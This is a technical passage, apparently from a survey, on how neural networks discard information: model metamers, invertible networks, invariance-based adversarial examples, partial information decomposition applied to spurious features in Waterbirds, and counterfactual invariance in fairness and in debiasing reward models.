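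These metamers do not show that a layer is insufficient for the label. Sufficiency concerns inputs that occur under the chosen family of distributions, and a family that describes photographs almost never produces an image of noise. A network can treat an image of noise the same as a photograph of a dog and still keep all the information that real photographs contain about the label. Passing the test also proves little, as Feather and colleagues point out, because a network that copied its input would pass.

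### Why studies disagree about late layers

Some earlier studies had found that late layers do have human-like invariances. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the conflict to the loss. Many researchers add a term to it:

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖ + λ · R(x)

Here R(x) scores the new image x, and λ sets how much that score counts. If R penalises rough, unnatural images, the results show some of the reference's colours and patterns even for a standard network. Without R, people judged the result closer to the reference than to the starting noise in only 5% of cases for a standard ResNet50, but in 99.5% for an adversarially trained one. Nanda and colleagues then chose an R that rewards images for differing from the reference on an automatic measure of visual similarity. With this term, even the adversarially trained networks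 had metamers that looked nothing like the reference.

The same level set can therefore contain both recognisable and unrecognisable images, and the loss affects which ones the search finds. Nanda and colleagues recommend leaving out R when comparing networks. Even without R, gradient descent does not sample a level set evenly, because the result also depends on the starting point and the path.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, seem to contradict Feather and colleagues more directly. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, needs no gradients, so researchers could also use it on brains, where they can record activity but not compute gradients. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts a list of 4,096 numbers, which a generator network turns into an image. It searches for an image whose activations at one stage differ as much as possible from the reference image's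 (the stretch), while a single output, such as the score for "cup", stays close to its reference value (the squeeze).

Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the pose or the number of objects. When 25 people sorted such images into 12 categories, stretching a late layer rather than an earlier one made images from a standard ResNet50 easier to recognise, but made images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 harder to recognise.

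Tausani and colleagues also made metamers from the same photographs and had other networks classify both kinds of image. The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained judges, whose answers agreed closely with people's:

| Source network | Stage matched or stretched | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 99% | 22% |
| Standard | Middle layer | 88% | 26% |
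| Standard | Late layer | 12% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained | Pixels | 99% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained | Middle layer | 99% | 86% |
| Adversarially trained | Late layer | 99% | 89% |

Most of the contradiction arises because the two methods test different parts of the network. A late-layer metamer keeps the late layer's activations fixed and lets everything before them vary, so it shows what the network discards on the way to that layer. Stretching the late layer changes those activations but keeps one output fixed, so it shows what the network discards after that layer. Stretching the pixels produces the closest equivalent to a metamer of the final output, and for the standard network those images are also hard to recognise.

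Because the generator learned from natural images, it also biases the search towards natural-looking pictures, much as a term R would.

Neither method matched its target exactly in these experiments. In one test on the adversarially trained network, Stretch-and-Squeeze images lowered the target output by 34% on average, so they were "invariant" only in a loose sense. The standard network's late-layer metamers were, on average, 357 units from their references at that layer. Two photographs of the same category were 385 units apart, so by this measure the metamers barely matched. For the adversarially trained network, the metamers were 8 units from their references, compared with 239 units between photographs of the same category.

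### Invariances that several networks share

If metamers are unrecognisable because each network has its own quirks, matching several networks at once should help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by optimising a single image for three or four networks in turn, ten steps at a time. With convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, metamers stayed recognisable even when the matched layer was 80% of the way through each network. The networks used to judge late-layer metamers classified them with an average accuracy of 42%, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

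Lukas and colleagues describe the metamers from convolutional networks as more human-like, but they judged this with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, not by testing people. More recognisable images also do not mean that any one network discards less, because an ensemble metamer has to lie in the level sets of all the networks at once. For example, if one network outputs the mean of two numbers and another outputs the first number, only (1,3) itself matches (1,3) on both. Several networks trained on the same X-rays might all respond to the hospital marker, and a metamer for the whole group could then preserve it.

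Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured how far invariances carry over between kinds of network. They sorted 80 image networks into 15 families by architecture and used each network's activations to predict people's brain responses to photographs. They made 9,000 metamers, each of which approximately preserved the responses predicted by every network in one family. The mean error was 0.09 within the same family and 0.41 in other families, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated images.

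The results also depended on which family the metamers were made with. Metamers made with the VGG family worked relatively well for other families, but other families' metamers preserved VGG's predictions less well. The MobileNet family showed the reverse. This pattern can arise when one network keeps more information about its input than another. For example, any metamer for a network that outputs the mean and the size of the difference is also a metamer for the averaging network, but the converse is false. Ono and colleagues caution that unequal constraints may explain part of the pattern, since the families contained between 1 and 15 networks and every search stopped after 800 steps. They did not ask people to recognise the images, so their results do not show whether late-layer invariances look meaningful.

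### Metamers that nobody can judge by eye

In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations. They kept the links fixed and searched for new features that matched the original activations in the first layer. On one dataset, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals (1 would mean the same up to scale), yet a standard graph network gave 96% of the items the same label as before.

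Xu and colleagues also give a formula for the size of a level set. Near a typical input, the number of independent directions in which the input can move without changing the output is

d − r

where d is the number of input features and r is the rank of the matrix of derivatives, which counts the directions that do affect the output. For the averaging network this is 2 − 1 = 1, so each level set is a line. A layer that turns 500 features into 64 numbers leaves at least 436 such directions. Large level sets are therefore unavoidable in a layer much narrower than its input, and they are harmless if the discarded directions have no bearing on the label. Xu and colleagues call the invariance they found excessive, but they did not check whether the new features ought to change the labels.

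Xu and colleagues also searched for different links that would leave the activations unchanged. The resulting graphs were almost identical in structure to the originals, yet only about 80% of the labels matched. They take this to suggest that such metamers do not exist for the two networks they tested. But the search may have missed metamers that do exist, especially since links are either present or absent and gradient descent works best on quantities that vary smoothly.

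### Swapping what an invertible network leaves out

An invertible network makes it possible to explore a level set without an approximate search. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier F that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and loses nothing in the process. The first few numbers, zₛ, are the scores for the classes, and the classifier uses only these. The remaining numbers, zₙ, hold everything else about the image. The researchers can take zₛ from one image and z̃ₙ from another and run the network backwards:

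x* = F⁻¹(zₛ, z̃ₙ)

The new image x* has the same class scores as the first image, apart from rounding. Varying zₙ in this way covers all the information about an image that the scores don't contain.

An invertible version of the averaging network outputs the mean m and the difference d, with inverse (m + d/2, m − d/2). Combining m = 2 from (1,3) with d = 6 from (10,4) gives (5,−1), which has the same mean as (1,3). For draws from N(θ,1), m and d are independent by Basu's theorem, so swapped pairs have the same distribution as real ones. An image's zₛ and zₙ, however, may depend on each other, so a swap can produce an image that would never occur naturally.

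Jacobsen and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 29.5%, compared with 24.7% to 30.4% for three standard networks. When they replaced one photograph's zₙ with another's, the resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient search on an ordinary ResNet152 gave similar results, though the match was only approximate.

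### When a classifier ignores a change in the true class

Jacobsen and colleagues call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class has changed but the classifier's output has not. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, a small alteration changes the output but not the true class. Invariance-based examples can occur even when a classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary data. In 100 dimensions, one network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10 with 100% accuracy. But Jacobsen and colleagues could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

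If the family includes the swapped images, the scores are not sufficient, because inputs with the same scores have different true classes. The scores may still be sufficient on the training distribution alone. Suppose shape and colour both agree with the label in every training image. Colour is then sufficient by itself, so a network can put all the information about shape into zₙ without losing accuracy. Swapping zₙ can then change the shape, which is the task content, without changing the scores.

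The chain rule for mutual information explains why ordinary training permits this:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;zₛ) + I(Y;zₙ | zₛ)

Training with log loss tends to increase the first term on the right. Once zₛ contains all the information about the label, the second term is zero, but zₙ can still contain the same information. In one of the networks, a classifier given only zₙ predicted the label better than the original scores did.

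Jacobsen and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to predict the label from zₙ, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. If this works perfectly, zₙ contains no information about the label, so every feature that predicts the label has to affect zₛ. After this training, swapping zₙ for handwritten digits changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

They tested the method on digits with an added clue that identified the digit in training but was missing or random in the test data. All the networks had almost no errors in training. Their error rates on the test data were:

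| Clue in training | Ordinary ResNet | Invertible network | Invertible network with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one pixel | 74% | 57% | 35% |
| Background texture | 88% | 74% | 60% |

The penalty reduced the invertible network's error rate by 22 and 14 percentage points, but many errors remained. The penalty trains the network not to discard the digit's shape, which is task content, but doesn't train it to discard the clue, because the clue also predicts the label in training.

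Adversarial training can make this failure worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small edits were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but they generated the metamers from noise, whereas this attack makes small edits to real inputs. If a small edit can turn a 3 into an 8, a network trained to ignore all edits of that size will miss the change of digit.

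### Changes that cancel out

Two inputs in the same level set can differ in a feature that the network does use. The averaging network uses the first number in each input, yet it gives (1,3) and (0,4) the same output because the second number rises by as much as the first falls.

Similar cancellation can happen in images. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes an algorithm that starts from one image and moves towards another while keeping the network's confidence nearly constant. It moves at right angles to the gradient, the direction in which confidence changes fastest. The final image looks almost identical to the second image but keeps the first one's prediction. If the unaltered second image gets a different prediction, the network responds to some difference between the two original images, but faint changes to the pixels have cancelled that response.

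An auditor might start with an X-ray that has a hospital marker and find a metamer without one. The layer may ignore the marker, or the search may have added a pattern that affects the activations in the same way. Because a metamer can differ from its reference in thousands of pixels, the pair alone does not show which happened. Restricting the search to the corner containing the marker would prevent changes elsewhere in the image from compensating for its removal, but a new pattern in the corner could still have the marker's effect on the activations. It is safer to replace the corner with the same region of a real, unmarked film and compare the activations, with no optimisation.

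## Measuring whether the training data favour a spurious feature

Metamers reveal which inputs a trained network treats alike. An auditor can also examine the training data to see whether they reward a network for using the spurious feature. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this before anyone trains a model. The first version, from 2024, measured the unique information in the spurious features, which is the information they carry about the label that the core features (the task content) cannot supply.

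### Splitting information into four parts

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two variables carry about a third. Here the two variables are the core features F (foreground) and the spurious features B (background), and the third is the label Y. Redundant information is available from either F or B alone. Unique information is available from only one of them. Synergistic information requires both, as with the two binary numbers that identify the hospital marker only when combined.

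Venkatesh, Gurushankar and Schamberg (2023), in *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information*, give the equations that the four parts must satisfy:

I(Y;F,B) = Uni(F) + Uni(B) + Red + Syn

I(Y;F) = Uni(F) + Red

I(Y;B) = Uni(B) + Red

There are three equations and four unknowns, so a definition of any one part determines the rest. Researchers have not agreed on which definition to use. Halder and colleagues adopt one that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014:

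Uni(B) = min over Q of I_Q(Y;B|F)

I_Q(Y;B|F) is the information that the spurious features B add about the label Y for someone who already knows the core features F, calculated under a joint distribution Q. The minimum runs over every Q that matches the real data in the relation between F and Y and the relation between B and Y, while the relation between F and B can vary. The minimum is therefore the least that B could add in any dataset consistent with those two relations.

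Venkatesh and colleagues interpret the unique information informally. Suppose someone who sees only F has to produce an imitation of B with the correct relation to the label. The unique information is the smallest number of bits about the label that they would need from elsewhere.

### When unique information is zero

Sometimes they need no help. F is Blackwell sufficient for B, regarding the label, if there is a random rule T that turns values of F into values of B with the right probabilities:

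P(b|y) = Σ_f P(f|y) · T(b|f)

The rule may add noise to F, but it cannot use the label. The statistician David Blackwell showed that if this condition holds, a person who observes F can do at least as well as one who observes B, whatever the loss function.

Halder and colleagues prove that Uni(B) is zero if and only if F is Blackwell sufficient for B. The proof has two directions:

1. If the minimum is zero, some permitted distribution Q makes B independent of the label given F. Under this Q, the probabilities of B given F depend only on F, so they provide the rule T.
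2. If a rule T exists, apply it to the real F to create an artificial B. The resulting distribution has the correct relation between B and the label, and the artificial B adds nothing to F, so the minimum is zero.

Ordinary sufficiency requires that, in the real data, B add no information about the label beyond what F provides. This is stronger than Blackwell sufficiency, which only requires that B add nothing to F in some dataset with the same two tables. A network that receives a whole image observes both F and B, but Blackwell sufficiency compares observing only one with observing only the other and ignores how the two depend on each other given the label, as Venkatesh and Schamberg (2021) stress in *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians*.

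### The coloured shapes again

In the running example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour 95%, independently given the label. If we flip the colour at random in one image out of 18, it agrees with the label 90% of the time, just as shape does. Colour is therefore Blackwell sufficient for shape, and shape has no unique information about the label. Shape is not Blackwell sufficient for colour, because adding noise to shape cannot raise its agreement with the label above 90%.

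If colour agrees only 85% of the time, the roles change. Flipping the shape in one image out of 16 gives an imitation colour with exactly 85% agreement, so colour has no unique information. The table gives the full decomposition in bits:

| Part of the information about the label | Colour agrees 95% | Colour agrees 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Unique to shape | 0 | 0.14 |
| Unique to colour | 0.18 | 0 |
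| Synergistic | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Colour can still help a network predict the label, despite the zero in the last column. For an image with shape 1, the probability of label 1 is 98% if the colour agrees and 61% if it does not. Colour adds 0.15 bits of information about the label beyond what shape provides, and the decomposition counts all of it as synergy.

In the imitation dataset, colour is a noisy copy of shape, so the two match in 94% of images and colour adds no information about the label once shape is known. In the real data, they match in only 78% of images because their errors are independent, so agreement between them is extra evidence. Unique information depends only on the two tables, which are the same for both datasets, so colour's unique information must be zero in both, and the datasets differ only in synergy.

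Whether the network can ignore colour at 85% agreement again depends on the loss. If only mistakes count, the network can ignore colour, because the best guess always follows shape. Under log loss, a network that uses colour has an average training loss of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for a network that uses only shape. Randomising the colours raises the first network's loss to 0.47 and leaves the second's unchanged.

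The hospital marker can have a larger effect and still have no unique information. If the two hospitals where half and a tenth of the patients are sick contribute equal numbers of films, we can imitate the marker's relation to disease by printing the first hospital's mark on 89% of films with an opacity and 30% of those without. The opacity is therefore Blackwell sufficient for the marker. But the probability that a patient with an opacity is sick also depends on the hospital, so a network that outputs accurate probabilities on these films has to use the marker.

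The information that a network loses by ignoring B is I(Y;B|F), which equals Uni(B) + Syn. An auditor could use this sum instead, but synergy can also come from task content, such as the negation words in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Suppose film reviews say "good" or "bad", with or without "not", and all four combinations are equally common. Neither the adjective nor the negation alone predicts the sentiment, but together they determine it, so they carry one bit of information about the sentiment, all of it synergy.

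Redundant information can also hide a shortcut. If shape and colour both match the label in every training image, the data contain one bit of redundant information and no other kind, yet a network could rely entirely on colour. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods based on dataset statistics or error patterns miss many harmful shortcuts when the data contain no counterexamples.

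In the 2025 version of the work, Halder and colleagues no longer treat unique information as the obvious measure. They compare several candidates on small examples that show what each one misses, then propose a new measure built from the decomposition. They report that, on six benchmark datasets, it agrees with how well the trained models generalise.

### The Waterbirds experiments

The 2024 version tested unique information on Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. In the training data, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

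Calculating the decomposition requires the joint distribution of bird, background and label, which nobody can estimate directly from thousands of pixel values. Halder and colleagues simplified the images first:

1. They used a mask supplied with the data to separate each bird from its background.
2. For the birds and for the backgrounds, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An extra term in the loss encouraged the compressed images to form clusters.
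3. They replaced each bird and each background with the number of its cluster.
4. They counted how often each combination of bird cluster, background cluster and label occurred, and calculated the four parts from these counts.

They also made three altered versions of the training data. In one, they reweighted the images so that all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. In the other two, every bird appeared against a mixture of land and water, made either by adding the two pictures together or by placing half of each side by side. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on unmixed images. Worst-group accuracy means accuracy on waterbirds against land, the rarest group in the original training data.

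| Training data | Unique to background (bits) | Unique to bird (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 | under 0.000001 | 0.018 | 29.8% |
| Reweighted | 0.00013 | 0.0091 | 0.023 | 86.6% |
| Backgrounds added together | 0.00010 | 0.0053 | 0.016 | 89.9% |
| Backgrounds side by side | 0.00007 | 0.0055 | 0.014 | 93.0% |

Accuracy rises as the background's unique information falls, which Halder and colleagues predicted. But nearly all the evidence comes from the contrast between the original data and the other three versions. Those three differ by less than 0.0001 bits, so their order could easily be an accident of the clustering. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, observe that existing studies use spurious signals much stronger than the core ones, such as a feature present in 97% of a class. Waterbirds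 is close to that extreme, so these results provide little evidence about weaker associations.

The estimates also conflict with what we know about the images. The bird's species determines the label, so if the photograph shows the species clearly, the bird is Blackwell sufficient for the background, and the background's unique information is exactly zero. The estimate is 0.167 bits because the clusters lose almost all of the bird's information about the label, retaining less than 0.006 of a possible 0.78 bits. They retain more of the background's information, 0.17 of the 0.54 bits that the group sizes imply.

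A second benchmark, Dominoes, has the same problem. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and the task is to name the vehicle. In one version the digit agrees with the label in 75% of training images, so it carries 0.19 bits about the label, which matches the estimate. But the estimate for the vehicle is only 0.015 bits, even though the trained network was right 91% of the time in the rare groups. If we could summarise the vehicle as a binary feature that was right 91% of the time for both cars and trucks, the digit would have no unique information, by the same argument as for shape and colour, but the estimate of its unique information was 0.173 bits.

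The estimated value may still be a useful measure of how much easier the background is to extract than the bird. That would be a form of usable information, measured with coarse clusters instead of a probe. A network might also learn the easier feature first. But the result then depends on the autoencoder and the number of clusters as well as on the data. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in a dataset can greatly affect the values.

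### What a non-zero value means

The theorem explains only the difference between zero and non-zero. The size of a non-zero value tells us a little about decisions. Venkatesh and colleagues show that, for any bounded loss, the unique information in B limits how much better someone could do on average with B alone than with F alone. For colour at 95% agreement, we can use Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how far two distributions can differ, to convert the 0.18 bits into a limit of 25 percentage points on the difference in error rates, whereas the actual difference is 5 points.

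A related quantity, deficiency, gives a tighter limit. It measures how far the best imitation of colour falls short without outside help, rather than how much help a perfect imitation would need. For the coloured shapes, the best imitation of colour is shape itself, and the deficiency is 0.024 bits. This limits the difference in error rates to 9 percentage points. Both limits compare one feature with the other, so they do not measure how much a network gains by using the two together.

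Values from different datasets are also hard to compare:

| Original training data | Unique to the spurious feature (bits) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.17 | 30% |
| Dominoes, first version | 0.17 | 91% |
| Dominoes, second version | 0.56 | 80% |

Waterbirds and the first version of Dominoes have almost the same unique information, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 61 points. The second version of Dominoes has over three times as much unique information, yet its accuracy is much closer to the first version's than to Waterbirds'. Even within the second version, the order is not always as predicted. Reweighting left 0.25 bits of unique information and gave 86.9% accuracy, while adding the backgrounds together left almost none and gave 85.5%.

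### Choosing the core features first

Someone must decide which features are core before the spuriousness can be calculated. If we treat colour as the core feature and shape as the spurious one, the spuriousness of the original coloured shapes falls from 0.18 bits to zero, even though the images are unchanged. Halder and colleagues agree that the two sets of features are not always easy to identify. Their masks can separate a bird from its background or a corner marker from the rest of an X-ray, but no mask can separate the lungs in an X-ray from the blur of the film.

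Comparing how informative the features are does not settle the choice either, since surface features and expressions were about equally informative in the emotion recordings of the 2026 FiLoRA study. Subtracting the third equation of the decomposition from the second gives

Uni(F) − Uni(B) = I(Y;F) − I(Y;B)

so two features with equal information about the label also have equal unique information. This could be zero for both, as it would be if shape and colour each agreed with the label 90% of the time. It could also be substantial for both. Venkatesh and Schamberg give the example of a target made of two independent numbers, where each variable is a noisy reading of a different one. Both readings carry the same amount of information about the target, but neither can replace the other. Equal mutual information therefore leaves open whether a network trained on the emotion recordings could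 do as well with the surface features as with the expressions.

The decomposition also describes the data, not the network trained on them. Two networks could learn from the same coloured shapes, one relying on colour and the other on shape, and the data would still have 0.18 bits of unique information in colour. Earlier training can affect which feature a network uses, and the ResNet-50 in these experiments had already been trained on other photographs. An auditor who finds a large value for the hospital marker has a reason to test whether the trained network relies on it, but the test is still needed if the value is zero.

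## Why statistical independence does not show that a feature is ignored

Comparing a trained network's outputs on films with and without the hospital marker does not show whether the network uses the marker. If the network flags 30% of each group as diseased, its output is ancillary with respect to the marker, but every output could still depend on the marker. The outputs can also differ between the groups when the network never uses the marker.

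### Which independence to expect

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the individual sense of "ignore". Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if the attribute Z had been z and everything else had been left alone. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′

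apart from cases that have probability zero. Ordinary datasets never contain both X(z) and X(z′) for the same case, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of invariance that such data can reveal.

They show that an invariant predictor depends only on the part of the input that Z does not affect. Whether that part is statistically independent of Z depends on how the data arose:

| How the data arose | Example | What an invariant output must satisfy |
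|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the input | Disease changes a film | Independent of the attribute among cases with the same label |
| The input shapes the label, and a hidden common cause links attribute and label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Book reviews are more positive, and book buyers vote more freely | Independent of the attribute overall |
| The input shapes the label, and selection links attribute and label | A site keeps only reviews that are positive or helpful | Independent of the attribute among cases with the same label |

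In the first case, the unaffected part of the input is connected to the attribute only through the label, so comparing inputs with the same label removes the connection. In the second, the two are unconnected, and comparing inputs with the same label would create a connection. For example, a badly written review that still got many votes is probably about a book, and so is probably positive. The third case also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that, given Z, the unaffected part contains all of the input's information about the label.

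X-rays belong to the first case. Suppose a network ignores the marker and flags every film that shows an opacity. It flags 50% of films at the hospital where half the patients are sick and 18% at the one where a tenth are, so someone comparing only these overall rates would wrongly conclude that it relies on the marker. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it flags the same share at both hospitals.

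Forcing the overall rates to be equal would make the network worse. A rule based on opacity alone can equalise them only by flagging films with and without an opacity equally often, which makes it useless. A rule that also uses the marker can flag every film with an opacity, plus 39% of the other films at the second hospital. This rule flags half of the films at each hospital and passes the comparison because it relies on the marker.

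Veitch and colleagues tested whether training a model to satisfy the independence condition that suits its data makes it more invariant. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict the scores of Amazon reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" so that the spelling carried a random binary attribute, which agreed with the label in 30% of the training reviews. During training they penalised differences between the output distributions for the two spellings, and afterwards they switched the spelling in each review. When they applied the penalty within each label, which suits these data, the switch changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews. When they applied it across all labels together, the best result was 2.8%.

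In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product belonged to the clothing category, and the attribute was the review's sentiment. The overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. The matching penalty also helped when the association between attribute and label changed. Without this penalty, a model that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance once the agreement between sentiment and label rose from 30% to 80%.

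Invariance can also exclude information that is useful for the task. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use this extra detail, even if detail predicts helpfulness in every dataset.

### The same conditions as fairness criteria

Fairness researchers apply these conditions to protected attributes such as sex or race. Veitch and colleagues explain that counterfactual invariance is then counterfactual fairness, independence of the output from the attribute is demographic parity, and independence given the label is equalised odds.

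Another common fairness criterion is confusingly called "sufficiency". It requires the label to be independent of the attribute given the output, so that patients who receive the same output are equally likely to be sick at either hospital. Statistical sufficiency is stronger because it requires the label to be independent of the whole input given the output. If the attribute is visible in the input, a statistically sufficient output always meets the fairness criterion, but an output can meet that criterion without being statistically sufficient. For example, if the hospitals had equal shares of sick patients, a network that gave every film the same output would meet the fairness criterion, even though its output would carry no information about disease.

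The table applies the criteria to three networks at the two hospitals. Where it gives two figures, the first hospital comes first.

| Network | Ignores the marker? | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Fairness "sufficiency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every film with an opacity | Yes | Fails: flags 50% and 18% of films | Holds | Fails: 90% and 50% of flagged patients are sick |
| Reports accurate probabilities of disease | No | Fails: average output is 50% and 10% | Fails: a film with an opacity gets 90% and 50% | Holds |
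| Flags extra films at the second hospital | No | Holds | Fails: flags 10% and 45% of healthy patients | Fails: 90% and 19% of flagged patients are sick |

Only equalised odds identifies the network that ignores the marker, as the theorem predicts for data in which the label affects the input. The fairness criterion called "sufficiency" favours a network that uses the marker, because the same opacity is stronger evidence of disease where more patients have it.

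### Why independence sets no limit on reliance

Veitch and colleagues note that even the right independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) generalise the necessity result by showing that a counterfactually invariant output is independent of the attribute given any valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that accounts for all the non-causal links between the attribute and the output. They also prove that no set of independences places any limit on how often the output would change if the attribute changed.

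In their simplest example, the attribute Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, U is a fair coin that is independent of Z, and the output is

Y = Z XOR U

which is 1 if exactly one of Z and U is 1. Whatever the value of Z, the output is 1 half the time, so it is independent of the attribute. Yet for any individual case, U is fixed, and changing Z always changes the output.

An X-ray network could behave like this if the patient's name appeared at random on the left or right of each film. Suppose the network flags a film if it has a marker or if the name is on the right, but not both. It flags half of the films with a marker and half of those without, among both sick and healthy patients. Yet removing the marker from any film that has one reverses the output. An auditor could discover this by comparing films with the name on the same side, but would first have to suspect that the side matters.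 If U is a cause that nobody records, the auditor cannot make this comparison.

Fawkes and Evans also work out what data on groups can reveal about a binary output. Each case belongs to one of four types, depending on whether its output is always 0, always 1, the same as Z, or the opposite of Z. If half of the outputs are 1 for each value of Z, the last two types must be equally common, but together they could make up anything from none to all of the cases. Other output rates give a limit. If a network flags 10% of films with a marker and 10% of films without, changing the marker can alter at most 20% of its outputs. Even then, every flagged film could have been flagged only because the marker was present or only because it was absent.

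Their result for discrete variables is even more restrictive. In almost all causal models, the only invariant functions are those that use no input affected by the attribute. If the attribute affects every input, only constant functions are invariant. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, suppose an input is 0 or 1 at random, and the attribute always raises it by 2. A function that outputs whether the input is even is then invariant, but it would not be if the attribute sometimes raised the input by 1.

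"Almost all" refers here to exact invariance, so a network counts as a failure even if its output would change for only one film in a million. An auditor might accept such a network, and in the BERT experiments, enforcing independence did bring models close to invariance. The lack of a limit on reliance is more serious for an audit, because a network can pass an independence test and still rely completely on the feature.

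The same gap is behind a dispute about fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) replies that, for any predictor with demographic parity, an adversary can construct a causal model that fits the data but makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. The XOR example is a model of this kind. Rosenblatt and Witter's first claim can also fail if the attribute and the label have a common cause, as the network that flags every opacity shows. As for their second claim, even if the modified algorithm is counterfactually fair, the original may not be.

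*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the criterion, describes a case where the two coincide. Suppose a feature X equals αA + e, where A is the protected attribute and e is independent of A. Someone who knows X, A and α can calculate e, and a predictor that uses only e satisfies both criteria. The calculation depends on the assumed equation, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

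### Reward models and the variability assumption

Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train it. A reward model trained on human preferences may also learn to favour long answers, or answers that agree with the user. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) give a proof that a reward model can avoid such features, in which they infer invariance from independence.

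They assume that hidden variables generate each text through an invertible process. Write S for a recorded spurious attribute, such as whether an answer contains a certain phrase, Z for the hidden variables that depend on S, and C for those that are independent of it. A learner finds hidden variables that reproduce the joint distribution of texts and S, and keeps one block of them independent of S. Ng and colleagues' theorem is that this block contains exactly the information in C, so it would not change if S did. The proof has three steps:

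1. The learned block is independent of S. The probability that it falls in any given region is therefore the same for every value of S.
2. Each of these events corresponds to an event about the true variables C and Z. By assumption, an event that depends on Z cannot have the same probability for every value of S, so it must be an event about C alone.
3. The learned block is therefore a function of C. Because the learned variables together are an invertible transformation of the true ones, the block contains all of C.

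The first step finds a part of the text that is ancillary for the family indexed by S. Under the second step's assumption, which Ng and colleagues call sufficient variability, ancillarity implies invariance. This assumption serves the same purpose as completeness, under which no non-trivial function of a statistic has a constant expectation, and therefore no non-trivial event defined by the statistic has a constant probability.

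A feature can be statistically independent of a variable and still change when that variable changes. Let Z be a single number with distribution N(S,1), where S is 1 or −1. The probability that Z lies between −1 and 1 is 0.477 for both values of S. The whole distribution of |Z| is also the same for both, so |Z| is ancillary. But |Z| is not invariant. With the noise fixed at 0.5, changing S from 1 to −1 changes Z from 1.5 to −0.5, so |Z| falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

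This breaks the theorem's assumption, but the conclusion might still hold under a weaker one. To refute the conclusion, we need another set of hidden variables that explains the texts equally well. One exists if there is also a variable C with distribution N(0,1), independent of Z and S. A learner could then replace (C, Z) with (C + |Z|, Z). This loses no information, because subtracting |Z| recovers C, and C + |Z| has the same distribution for both values of S. A learner has no reason in the data to prefer C to C + |Z|, but only C would stay the same if S changed.

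If S could take any value in an interval, the family of distributions for Z would be complete, and |Z| would no longer be ancillary. The assumption would still fail as stated. C is equally likely to be positive or negative, so C and Z have the same sign with probability ½ whatever the value of S. That event depends on Z and has the same structure as the XOR example. As before, this does not show that the conclusion is false.

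The largest part of the data that is independent of an attribute is also not always unique, as the earlier example of two coins showed. In the version in the online essay *How to Throw Away Information*, the attribute is whether the number of heads is odd or even, and either coin alone is independent of it. If a mechanism flips the first coin and then sets the second to give the required parity, changing the parity changes the second coin but not the first. A mechanism that flips the second coin and then sets the first produces the same joint distribution.

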